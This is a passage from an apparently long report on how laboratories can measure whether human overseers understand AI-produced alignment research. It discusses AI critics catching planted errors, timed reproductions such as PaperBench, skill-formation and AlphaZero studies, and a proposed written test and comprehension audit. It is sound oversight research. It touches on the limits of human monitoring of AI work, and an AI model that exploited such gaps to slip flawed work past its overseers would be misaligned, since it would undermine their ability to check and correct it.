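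This is a strong reply to the worry about hidden errors, at least for flaws that a model can recognise and describe. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could sometimes detect a flaw without explaining it, and no clear evidence that this gap narrowed in larger models. A critic model may also miss the same errors as the system it checks. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) mentions this risk for AI tools that help people rate AI-written fact-checks.

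More recent results are mixed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot of AI reviews at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The system caught more inserted errors than an ordinary language model, and survey respondents preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. It was less good at judging which problems mattered most. The survey also measured approval, which the 2024 experiment suggests treating with caution.

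*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well non-specialists judged answers from GPT-4. In the first experiment, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, some participants received the model's guidance on how to check its claims online. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Experts would probably do better. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and concluded that its participants had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

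### Reporting detection with and without help

A person's score with AI help can hide how little that person contributes. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, people working with the AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. They helped mainly by reporting fewer bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers in Saunders and colleagues' study edited only 15% of the model's critiques they used.

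Suppose reviewers at two laboratories each catch 15 of 20 planted errors with the same AI critic. Without it, reviewers at the first laboratory catch 9 and those at the second catch 3. The two laboratories are equally well protected for now. But if a new generation of agents makes errors that the critic can't detect, the first laboratory's reviewers would be much better at catching them on their own. The aided scores alone would not show this difference.

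To measure both, a laboratory can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, enforces this order and then shows the two assessments side by side. One drawback is that reviewers see the work twice, which might improve their score even without the AI. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by giving the aided and unaided versions of each task to different people, though that requires more reviewers.

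The laboratory should report hit rates and false alarm rates for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It should also check whether people find fewer of the errors that the AI misses when they have its critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues people attend to, so reviewers who see one might overlook errors they would otherwise have found. If the AI catches 14 of 20 planted errors, only six are left for this comparison, so the laboratory would have to combine many tests to detect the effect.

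## How long people take to reproduce a result independently

One way to test whether people could do a piece of research themselves is to give them a description of the result and time how long they take to reproduce it. This ability is part of what Heidari and Mohseni call capability retention. Planted errors test only whether people can find faults in the research.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and redesigning

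In the sycophancy experiment, an extra training step cut sycophantic answers from 30% to 10%. Someone who *reruns* it uses the original code to check that the same figures come out. Someone who *rebuilds* it reads the paper, writes new code and trains the model again. Someone who *redesigns* it tests the same conclusion another way, for example on a model that has to write long reports.

Rerunning a study's code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but takes hardly any understanding of the method. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) attributes the high success rate of one agent, Claude Code, mainly to its ability to read code, install software, fix errors and run analyses. A competent programmer could do all of this without knowing what the study was about.

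Rebuilding takes more understanding, because the person has to turn each sentence of the description into working code. Redesigning takes the most, because a good new test depends on knowing what could make the conclusion false. In the sycophancy example, rebuilding would give the same misleading result, because the training step would shorten the answers again. Only the test with long reports would be likely to expose the problem.

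Rerunning a result doesn't count as independent reproduction because, as *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues, researchers who can rerun a result but not rebuild it don't truly understand why the method works. The paper also argues that having the code did not help researchers understand two well-known machine-learning methods, word2vec and Adam, and may even have delayed that understanding.

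### PaperBench and its human baseline

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers chose papers that gave enough detail to work from and could be reproduced on a single computer. Each agent received a paper and an addendum in which the original authors clarified anything ambiguous. It had to write the code from scratch, including a script to run the experiments. The researchers then ran the script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

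The agents were allowed to search the web but not to use the authors' code or anybody else's reimplementation. A program searched their logs for forbidden web addresses, and people reviewed the matches and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

For each paper, Starace and colleagues and one of the original authors wrote a grading tree. It divides the reproduction into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. Each leaf requires that the code is right, that it ran, or that the result matches the paper. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of the parts below it.

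Suppose the tree for the sycophancy experiment has two branches: the new training step, with a weight of 3, and a comparison with older methods, with a weight of 1. The training branch has three equally weighted leaves, for correct code, a completed training run and the reported fall in sycophancy. Someone who writes the code and completes the run, but doesn't get the fall and never starts the comparison, scores

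(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 50%.

That person gets half marks without matching a single result.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They made three separate attempts at each of four papers, each working on the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants recorded their hours on timesheets, including time when experiments ran unattended.

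After 48 hours, people's best attempts scored an average of 41.4% on three of the papers. Work on the fourth, *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, had stopped at 24 hours. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It led at first but hardly improved after the first hour. People progressed slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still working to understand the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

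The 41.4% makes the human attempts look more complete than they were. Weighted by importance, they met 72.4% of the requirements for code, but only 20.4% of those for running it and 8.9% of those for matching results. Even the best of three capable people did not come close to fully reproducing a strong human-made paper in 48 hours. Overseers' failure to reproduce an AI-produced paper in that time is therefore not evidence of an unusually large comprehension gap.

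PaperBench provides much less evidence of how well the participants understood the papers. Nobody asked them to explain a method, and a low score for matching results could mean only that the training was slow. AI assistants may have written some of the code. The best of three attempts is also better than a typical one. People who pick papers they feel confident about may do better than overseers, who often can't choose. Since people wrote all the papers, the study can't show whether AI-produced research takes longer to reproduce.

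### Newer AI systems

AI agents have since caught up with the participants on writing code. PaperBench's cheaper Code-Dev version grades the code without running it. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a score of 73.7% on this version, compared with 73.5% for a system called DeepCode. *DeepCode* (2025) compares its system with the human figure of 72.4%, but that figure comes from only three papers, and the participants also had to spend time running experiments. Code-Dev is also a poor guide to full reproduction, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark when Starace and colleagues tested o1.

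Agents do worse when a test requires correct results. On *PRBench* (2026), which covers physics papers, the best agent scored 34% overall, but no agent completed a reproduction from start to finish. The best agent understood the methods and followed instructions well but usually got the numbers wrong. In October, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on 93 tasks from several disciplines, taking about six hours per task. The model passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 tasks (14%). The papers and grading differ from PaperBench's, so the 59% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra would beat the human score of 41.4% on PaperBench.

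If this progress continues, a laboratory could soon have many successful reproductions done without human involvement. These would be useful evidence that its results are real, but the laboratory would still have to time people reproducing them to find out whether its staff could obtain those results themselves.

### Measuring the hours

A usable measure is the number of hours a qualified person takes to reproduce a paper's main result within a stated tolerance, compared with the time for matched human-made papers. Using one main result requires much less work than PaperBench's rubric trees, which took weeks each to write and which experts needed tens of hours to apply when grading a single attempt by hand.

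The laboratory should set the tolerance before anyone starts. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) scores an AI reproduction by the gap between its performance and that of the official code, and the same approach would work for people. But a tolerance can be too strict. Suppose the sycophancy experiment used 200 test questions per model, and a reproduction must find a drop within 5 percentage points of the reported 20-point drop. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, about a fifth of perfect reproductions would miss this target by chance. With 1,000 questions per model, fewer than 1% would.

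The human-written papers used for comparison should resemble the AI-produced ones in topic, type of experiment and training time. If the median time to reproduce a result is 60 hours for the AI-produced papers and 40 for the human-written ones, the ratio is 1.5. Ideally, the people reproducing the results would not know which papers came from an AI.

This comparison also needs a rule for people who don't finish. Suppose ten people try to reproduce a result, with a limit of 48 hours, and four succeed, after 12, 20, 30 and 42 hours. Those four took 26 hours on average, but reporting that as the time needed to reproduce the result would be misleading, because the other six hadn't finished after 48 hours. The median lies between the fifth and sixth finishing times, which are unknown, so we can say only that it is more than 48 hours.

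Averaging only the people who finished can make a result look easier to reproduce just because the laboratory set a shorter deadline. With a limit of 24 hours, only two people would have succeeded, and their average would be 16 hours. Counting each unfinished attempt as 48 hours gives an average of 39.2 hours, which is better but still too low, since all six people who hadn't finished by then would have needed longer.

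A safer measure is the share of people who have succeeded by particular times. Here, 20% succeeded within 24 hours and 40% within 48. If 70% of people reproduced a matched human-made paper within 48 hours, the laboratory could compare 40% with 70% without knowing either median. With only ten people for each paper, though, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, recommends a method that also handles people who stop at different times. Survival analysis models the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Here the event is a successful reproduction, and each attempt counts for as long as it lasted. Suppose that two of the six people who didn't finish had left after 25 hours to work on something else. Eight people were still trying after the second success, and six after those two left. The estimated share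 who would not have finished within 48 hours is

9/10 × 8/9 × 5/6 × 4/5 ≈ 0.53.

The estimated success rate is therefore 47%, compared with 40% if the two who left count as failures.

This estimate assumes that the people who left were as likely to succeed as those who stayed. If they left because they were stuck, 47% is too high. PaperBench broke this assumption by stopping the weaker attempts at each paper after a week. A survival analysis that treated those attempts as ordinary departures would make people look faster than they were.

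Even a very long time limit may change which results count as reproducible. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff studied his own attempts to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, with interruptions, so that paper would have looked impossible to reproduce under a four-year limit.

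### What else changes the time

Missing documentation can add hours to a reproduction, however easy the method is to understand. Someone who understands a method perfectly may still spend 20 hours guessing one missing setting. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) reports that only a third of researchers share their data and even fewer share their code. Differences in software versions, hardware and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) can then prevent others from getting the same result.

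This could bias the comparison in favour of AI-produced research, because an agent can easily record every setting. Its results might take less time to reproduce than human-made ones even if people understood them less well. A laboratory could partly correct this bias by writing addenda like PaperBench's for both sets of papers, supplying the missing settings without explaining why the methods work.

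The laboratory should report working time and machine time separately, because two results can take the same total time but very different amounts of human work. A result that takes 10 hours of reading and coding and 30 hours of training has the same 40-hour total as one that takes 35 hours of reading and coding and 5 of training. For short experiments like those in Anthropic's August study, where each training run took about half an hour, nearly all of the time would be working time. Everyone should also have the same hardware. In PaperBench, four of the human attempts had a faster GPU than the others.

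Prior skill matters too. Raff attempted all 255 papers himself, and he points out that someone with another background might have found different ones difficult. He suggests recording each person's experience and education along with their hours. A laboratory could also give each participant one AI-produced result and one matched human-made paper, in random order, so that differences in skill affect both equally.

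Over several years, however, the laboratory also wants to measure changes in its staff's skill. If they take 30 hours to reproduce a standard set of human-made papers this year and 50 hours in three years' time, they may be losing the ability to do research without AI. Each year's ratio of the time for AI-produced papers to the time for human-made ones would hide this decline, because both times would rise together. The laboratory should therefore report the hours as well as the ratio.

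AI help can shorten reproduction time without improving anyone's understanding. Independent reproduction rules out help from the AI that produced the result, but another model could write the code just as well. If an agent can rebuild a result in six hours, a person could give it the paper, wait, and finish in about the same time. The laboratory should therefore test people both with and without AI, as with planted errors.

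### Why quick successes and failures can both mislead

A person can reproduce a result quickly without knowing why the method works. In the sycophancy example, a clear paper might list the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps. An experienced engineer could follow these instructions and get a fall from 30% to 10% within a day without ever reading the model's answers. The better the instructions, the less the engineer has to think. A short reproduction time is therefore good evidence that the description is complete and the engineer is competent, but poor evidence that the engineer could predict when the method will fail.

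A failure to reproduce a result is also hard to interpret, because the result may be false. Suppose that 20% of a laboratory's results are false, and that qualified people reproduce a true result within 48 hours 60% of the time and appear to reproduce a false one 5% of the time by luck. After one failed attempt, the chance that the result is false rises from 20% to 37%. After three independent failures, it is 77%. But if all three people failed because the paper left out one setting, the second and third failures add very little evidence that the result is false.

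A person who fails to reproduce a false result may understand it better than the people who approved it. Counting the attempt as unfinished would penalise the laboratory for having a good overseer. Participants should therefore be able to end an attempt by explaining why they think the result is wrong. If an independent expert confirms the explanation, the laboratory can record the attempt as a separate outcome.

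### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two AI-written papers with flaws that a rerun would not have revealed. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. This resembles redesigning, because the authors and the agents worked on the same question separately and could choose different methods.

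One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a "trait space" and control it by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other was how to build an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model becomes substantially less accurate on new data, but not for harmless changes, and it has to work without access to the right answers.

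Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. But they settled on an approach too early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. It trained models to show five traits, including cheerfulness and verbosity, and measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. The other agent tried several warning signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did no better than simpler methods, and wrote a paper about this negative result.

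The reviewers rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6. He objected that the traits seemed hand-picked and that the word counts might be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the paper on alarms 1 out of 6. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called the paper's claim that no internal signal could help a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

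Someone who reran the agents' code might have matched every number and still missed these objections. Objecting as Nguyen did requires knowing that the agent could have tried other signals.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. However, the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. A repeat of the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though newer models might do better.

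Kirgis and colleagues don't report how many hours either review took. They say only that grading in this depth takes experts days, which is why they could study just two papers. That estimate doesn't include the months the reviewers had already spent on the same questions. Most overseers would judge an agent's paper without that preparation, so they would probably need longer to find the same flaws and might not find them.

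## Explaining and extending AI work without help: programmers and chess grandmasters

The two reviewers who rejected the agents' papers could object to them because they already knew what else the agents might have tried. A test taken without help measures this kind of knowledge. Two experiments, one with programmers and one with chess grandmasters, help show how to design such a test for alignment research.

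### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers understood a tool they had just used with an AI assistant's help. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 of them to work with an AI assistant and 26 without one.

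Everyone began with a short warm-up exercise without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. Finally, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered seven concepts from the tasks and tested whether people could explain ideas, read code and find bugs.

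According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because the study had only 52 people, and the 95% interval for d runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

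The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which are probably the most relevant to an overseer. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown by type of question, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. They think the group without AI learned by fixing their own mistakes. These participants ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio itself.

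They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
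| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. These groups are small. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked more conceptual questions.

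The two people who scored 86% worked in nearly the same way as the four who scored 39%, but also asked follow-up questions after getting the code. The amount of AI-written code each person accepted would not have distinguished the two groups.

Other experiments have found opposite overall effects of AI on learning, but similar differences between people who ask for explanations and people who ask for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered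 later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. This is further evidence that how much people use AI is a poor proxy for what they understand.

Shen and Tamkin studied novices learning a library, which differs from experts reviewing research. Their participants had about an hour, had no professional reason to learn Trio, and took a quiz immediately afterwards. An alignment researcher already knows the field and may need to remember a result for months. But an overseer who receives a finished result from an agent does even less of the work than somebody who pastes in code from a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their assistant did, but they didn't test this. The gap of 15 to 17 points is therefore a poor guide to the gap in a laboratory. A laboratory could still copy the study's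 format, letting people use AI while they work but not during the quiz.

Keeping AI out of the test can be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings, and some also used it for the quiz. Shen and Tamkin then recruited through a different platform and checked screen recordings. If a quarter of a laboratory's staff secretly used AI and scored 95% while everyone else scored 50%, the average would be a misleading 61%. The simplest solution is to hold the test in a supervised room.

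### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Chess engines were Carter's main example of AI systems whose ideas people can't fully understand. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the world's best players could learn some of those ideas. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games.

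AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, written as a vector v. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in its training, they chose positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had also considered. They then looked for a vector such that

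v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line and a worse line. In other words, the concept must be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. (For a concept that AlphaZero is trying to avoid, the inequality points the other way.) Many vectors can meet this condition, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of them at zero.

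Many of the resulting vectors were useless because they applied to only one position or described something players already knew. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these:

- *Teachability:* They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
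- *Novelty:* They checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Out of 1,000 candidate concepts, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters then took part, all of them current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, and the study had three phases:

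1. The player solves four puzzles for each concept, which gives a baseline.
2. The player sees the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred. Nobody names the concepts or says which puzzles belong together.
3. The player solves new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
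|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

For player 4, the published paper gives a gain of 6 points, which matches the final score of 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), but not the published paper's own count of 7 out of 15.

Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the gains varied this much between concepts, the standard error should be at least 0.3. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the improvement, but the true average could be from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

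The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After seeing a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero, the players may just have started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, because although puzzles were assigned to the two phases at random, each player saw only a few. But the scores may understate what some players learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

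Training on random positions served as a control for the early version of AlphaZero, but the grandmasters had no such control. Adding a similar one wouldn't require more grandmasters. Each player could solve puzzles for eight concepts, study AlphaZero's solutions for four chosen at random, and then solve new puzzles for all eight. If the player improved as much on the concepts they hadn't studied as on those they had, the teaching would have had only a general effect.

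This is modest evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Carter's worry, since people apparently can learn some ideas that didn't come from other people. But Schut and colleagues showed only the most teachable ideas to the best players in the world. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether an ordinary expert could learn the same ideas, or whether anyone could learn the ones that the filters removed.

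### Recall, explanation, prediction and transfer

One of the puzzles helps separate four abilities that people often lump together as "understanding". In this position the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen and still come out ahead, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

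| Ability | In the chess puzzle | In the sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Remember that the bishop goes to g5 | Remember that sycophancy fell from 30% to 10% |
| Explanation | Say that the move provokes a weakness near Black's king | Say that training shortened the answers, which left less room for flattery |
| Prediction | Say whether the queen sacrifice would work with the pawn still on h7 | Say whether sycophancy would still fall if the model had to write long reports |
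| Transfer | Find a similar plan in a new position | Design a training step that reduces flattery without shortening the answers |

Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered the first three abilities. In one question, people had to say what happens to a parent task in Trio when one of its child tasks fails. In another, they had to read code and work out when each task would start and finish. The quiz left out code writing, so it did not test whether people could build something new with the library.

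The chess study scored only transfer, but it suggests that people can transfer an idea without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues say that their own descriptions of the concepts may miss something, and that it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. Yet the player who studied that concept went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two.

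Solving new positions is stronger evidence of understanding than repeating an explanation, which people can do from memory. If the players had faced the old puzzles again in the third phase, they could have scored perfectly just by remembering AlphaZero's moves. A player guessing at a new position also has dozens of legal moves to choose from, although a grandmaster would seriously consider only a few. Answers are scored by whether they match AlphaZero's, so nobody has to judge whether they merely sound good.

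Repeating an explanation is an even less reliable sign of understanding in alignment research, where the original explanation may be wrong. The agents in Anthropic's August study wrote down the reasoning behind each method before they had any results. An overseer who accurately repeated that reasoning might be repeating a bad guess, and a grader who compared the answer with the mini-paper would give it full marks. Asking the overseer to predict the result of a new experiment could expose the mistake.

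Overseers need more than transfer. Someone who has a good intuition for which methods will work but can't put it into words can't explain or defend a claim to anyone else. A test should therefore require reasons as well as answers.

### Why people overrate their own understanding

Asking overseers to rate their own understanding of a result would be much easier, but such ratings have a problem that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 and called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question about each that required knowledge of the mechanism,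 read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). Later studies have found that experts, as well as novices, overestimate their understanding.

One reason people overestimate their understanding may be that they confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An overseer who knows how to run a training step and that it lowers sycophancy could easily feel that they understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Overseers may be especially prone to this mistake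 because they can question the agent that did the research at any time.

Therefore, if 90% of a laboratory's staff said they understood the results they had approved, that would be weak evidence that they did. Their answers would probably be more realistic if they first had to explain one of those results. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants in the AI group rated their own learning lower than those in the other group rated theirs, so self-ratings carry some information. But participants gave these ratings after the quiz, which had just exposed the gaps in their knowledge.

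A laboratory also shouldn't use the size of the drop to measure the comprehension gap. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing made people say they knew less about unrelated things. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, they rated their knowledge of how snow forms lower. Suppose half of a laboratory's overseers explain an AI-produced result and the other half explain something unrelated. If their ratings of how well they understand the AI result fall by 1.5 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, only 0.5 points of the first group's drop are specific to that result.

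Even that half point reflects only the gaps people noticed. Someone who writes a confident but wrong explanation may see no reason to lower their rating. To find the gaps people miss, researchers have to compare what people say they understand with what they can do.

### A test for one alignment finding

*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues that scientists can expose their own illusions of understanding with tools such as preregistration, in which they record their predictions before they see the data. A test for overseers can work the same way. Suppose an AI-produced paper reports the sycophancy experiment but never mentions that the answers became shorter. Participants get five hours with the paper, code and data, and may use AI if they normally would. They then take a two-hour supervised test without AI, but keep the paper so they don't have to memorise it. The test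 is written rather than oral so that graders needn't know who gave which answer.

The test begins with the failure condition, because the later questions would give away some good answers. Each participant names a condition in which the method should fail and explains why. "It will fail if the learning rate is zero" is true but shows no understanding of this particular method. To identify such answers, the organisers can give only the abstract to a separate group and ask them the same question. An answer then earns one point for each of the following:

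- The condition is specific enough to test.
- Few people who read only the abstract named it.
- The reason fits how the method works.
- The method does fail when the organisers try it.

Next, participants predict the results of variations that the organisers have already run but kept secret. In one variation, the model has to write reports of at least 1,000 words. Participants divide 100% probability among three outcomes: sycophancy still falls by at least 15 percentage points, it falls by 5 to 15 points, or it falls by less than 5. Their score is the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes, which is an extension of the Brier score.

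Suppose sycophancy falls by only 2 points. Someone who had noticed the short answers might have given the three outcomes 10%, 20% and 70%, and would score

0.1² + 0.2² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.14.

Someone who trusted the headline result might have said 70%, 20% and 10%, and would score 1.34. A person who admitted to having no idea, and gave each outcome a third, would score 0.67. The organisers can convert these scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than admitting ignorance:

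100 × (1 − score / 0.67).

The first person then gets 79 and the second about −100.

A participant could predict the result of a single variation by luck, so ten would be better. The effect should survive in about half of them, so that a participant can't do well by always predicting failure. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, someone who tossed a coin would still get eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. The organisers should also run each variation several times and drop any with an unclear result. This is practical for small models. If each training run took half an hour, as in Anthropic's August study, ten variations with five runs each would take 25 hours on one GPU.

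In the last part, participants write a one-page plan for the next experiment. A weak plan might be to repeat the training on a larger model and see what happens. A strong one might be to tell the original model to keep its answers as short as the trained model's, then compare how often each flatters users. If both models do so equally rarely, the training probably adds nothing beyond making answers shorter. A plan earns one point each for addressing a real doubt about the finding, isolating one explanation, including enough data to detect the effect, and saying what the participant would conclude from each possible result.

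Two experts grade the failure conditions and the plans without knowing who wrote them or what grades the other expert gave. If their grades differ by more than one point, a third expert decides. The graders will know which paper an answer is about, so the organisers should put all the papers in the same format and remove signs of who or what wrote them. The laboratory should report how often the graders agree and a separate score for each of the three parts, since someone may be good at predicting results but bad at planning experiments.

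### The comparison with human-written papers

To provide a baseline, the organisers should randomly assign each participant an AI-produced paper or a human-written one on a similar topic, and test both groups with the same kind of questions. The human-written papers should be unpublished or very recent, so that nobody already knows them.

With only one paper of each kind, any difference might come from the topic or the writing quality, so six matched pairs would be better. The test needs about 30 people in each group, or five for each of the 12 papers, to have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. At seven hours per person, this would take 420 hours of participants' time, plus grading. A laboratory with fewer staff could use 30 people in total by giving each person one AI-produced paper and one human-written paper from a different pair, in random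 order.

The people who read only the abstracts also provide a baseline, because a good researcher can guess some of the answers without reading the paper. Suppose the average scores are as follows:

| Paper | Abstract only | Full paper | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| AI-produced | 35 | 50 | 15 |

Readers of the AI-produced papers scored 15 points lower than readers of the human-written papers, and they learned only half as much from what they read.

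The laboratory could repeat the test with new variations after three months, since overseers may have to act on a result long after they approved it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came too soon after the task to show how much people would remember.

A low score might also mean that the result is hard for anyone to predict. To check this, the organisers can give the test to the researchers who wrote the human papers and to the agents that wrote the rest. If the agents score 80 on their own papers and the overseers score 50, the overseers are missing something that can be known, and better explanations or more reading time might help. If the agents also score about 50, more reading probably won't help, and the laboratory needs further experiments to learn why the method works.

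## Oral examination of the responsible researchers: the comprehension audit proposal

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of a laboratory's work, study it, and question the people who directed it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. An oral examiner can ask follow-up questions when an answer seems weak, whereas a written test puts the same questions to everyone. Outside evaluators already test laboratories' models and review their safety procedures, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to audit what the staff understand.

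### How an audit works

Auditors examine one *contribution* at a time. A contribution is a meaningful piece of research or development that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, and for which some person or team is accountable. It could be a new dataset, a change to the way a laboratory trains its models, or a finished experiment and its conclusions. It can be any size and may include the output of hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the agents and accepted their results has to answer for all of it. In the sycophancy example, the contribution would be the extra training step, the experiment that tested it, and the claim that it works.

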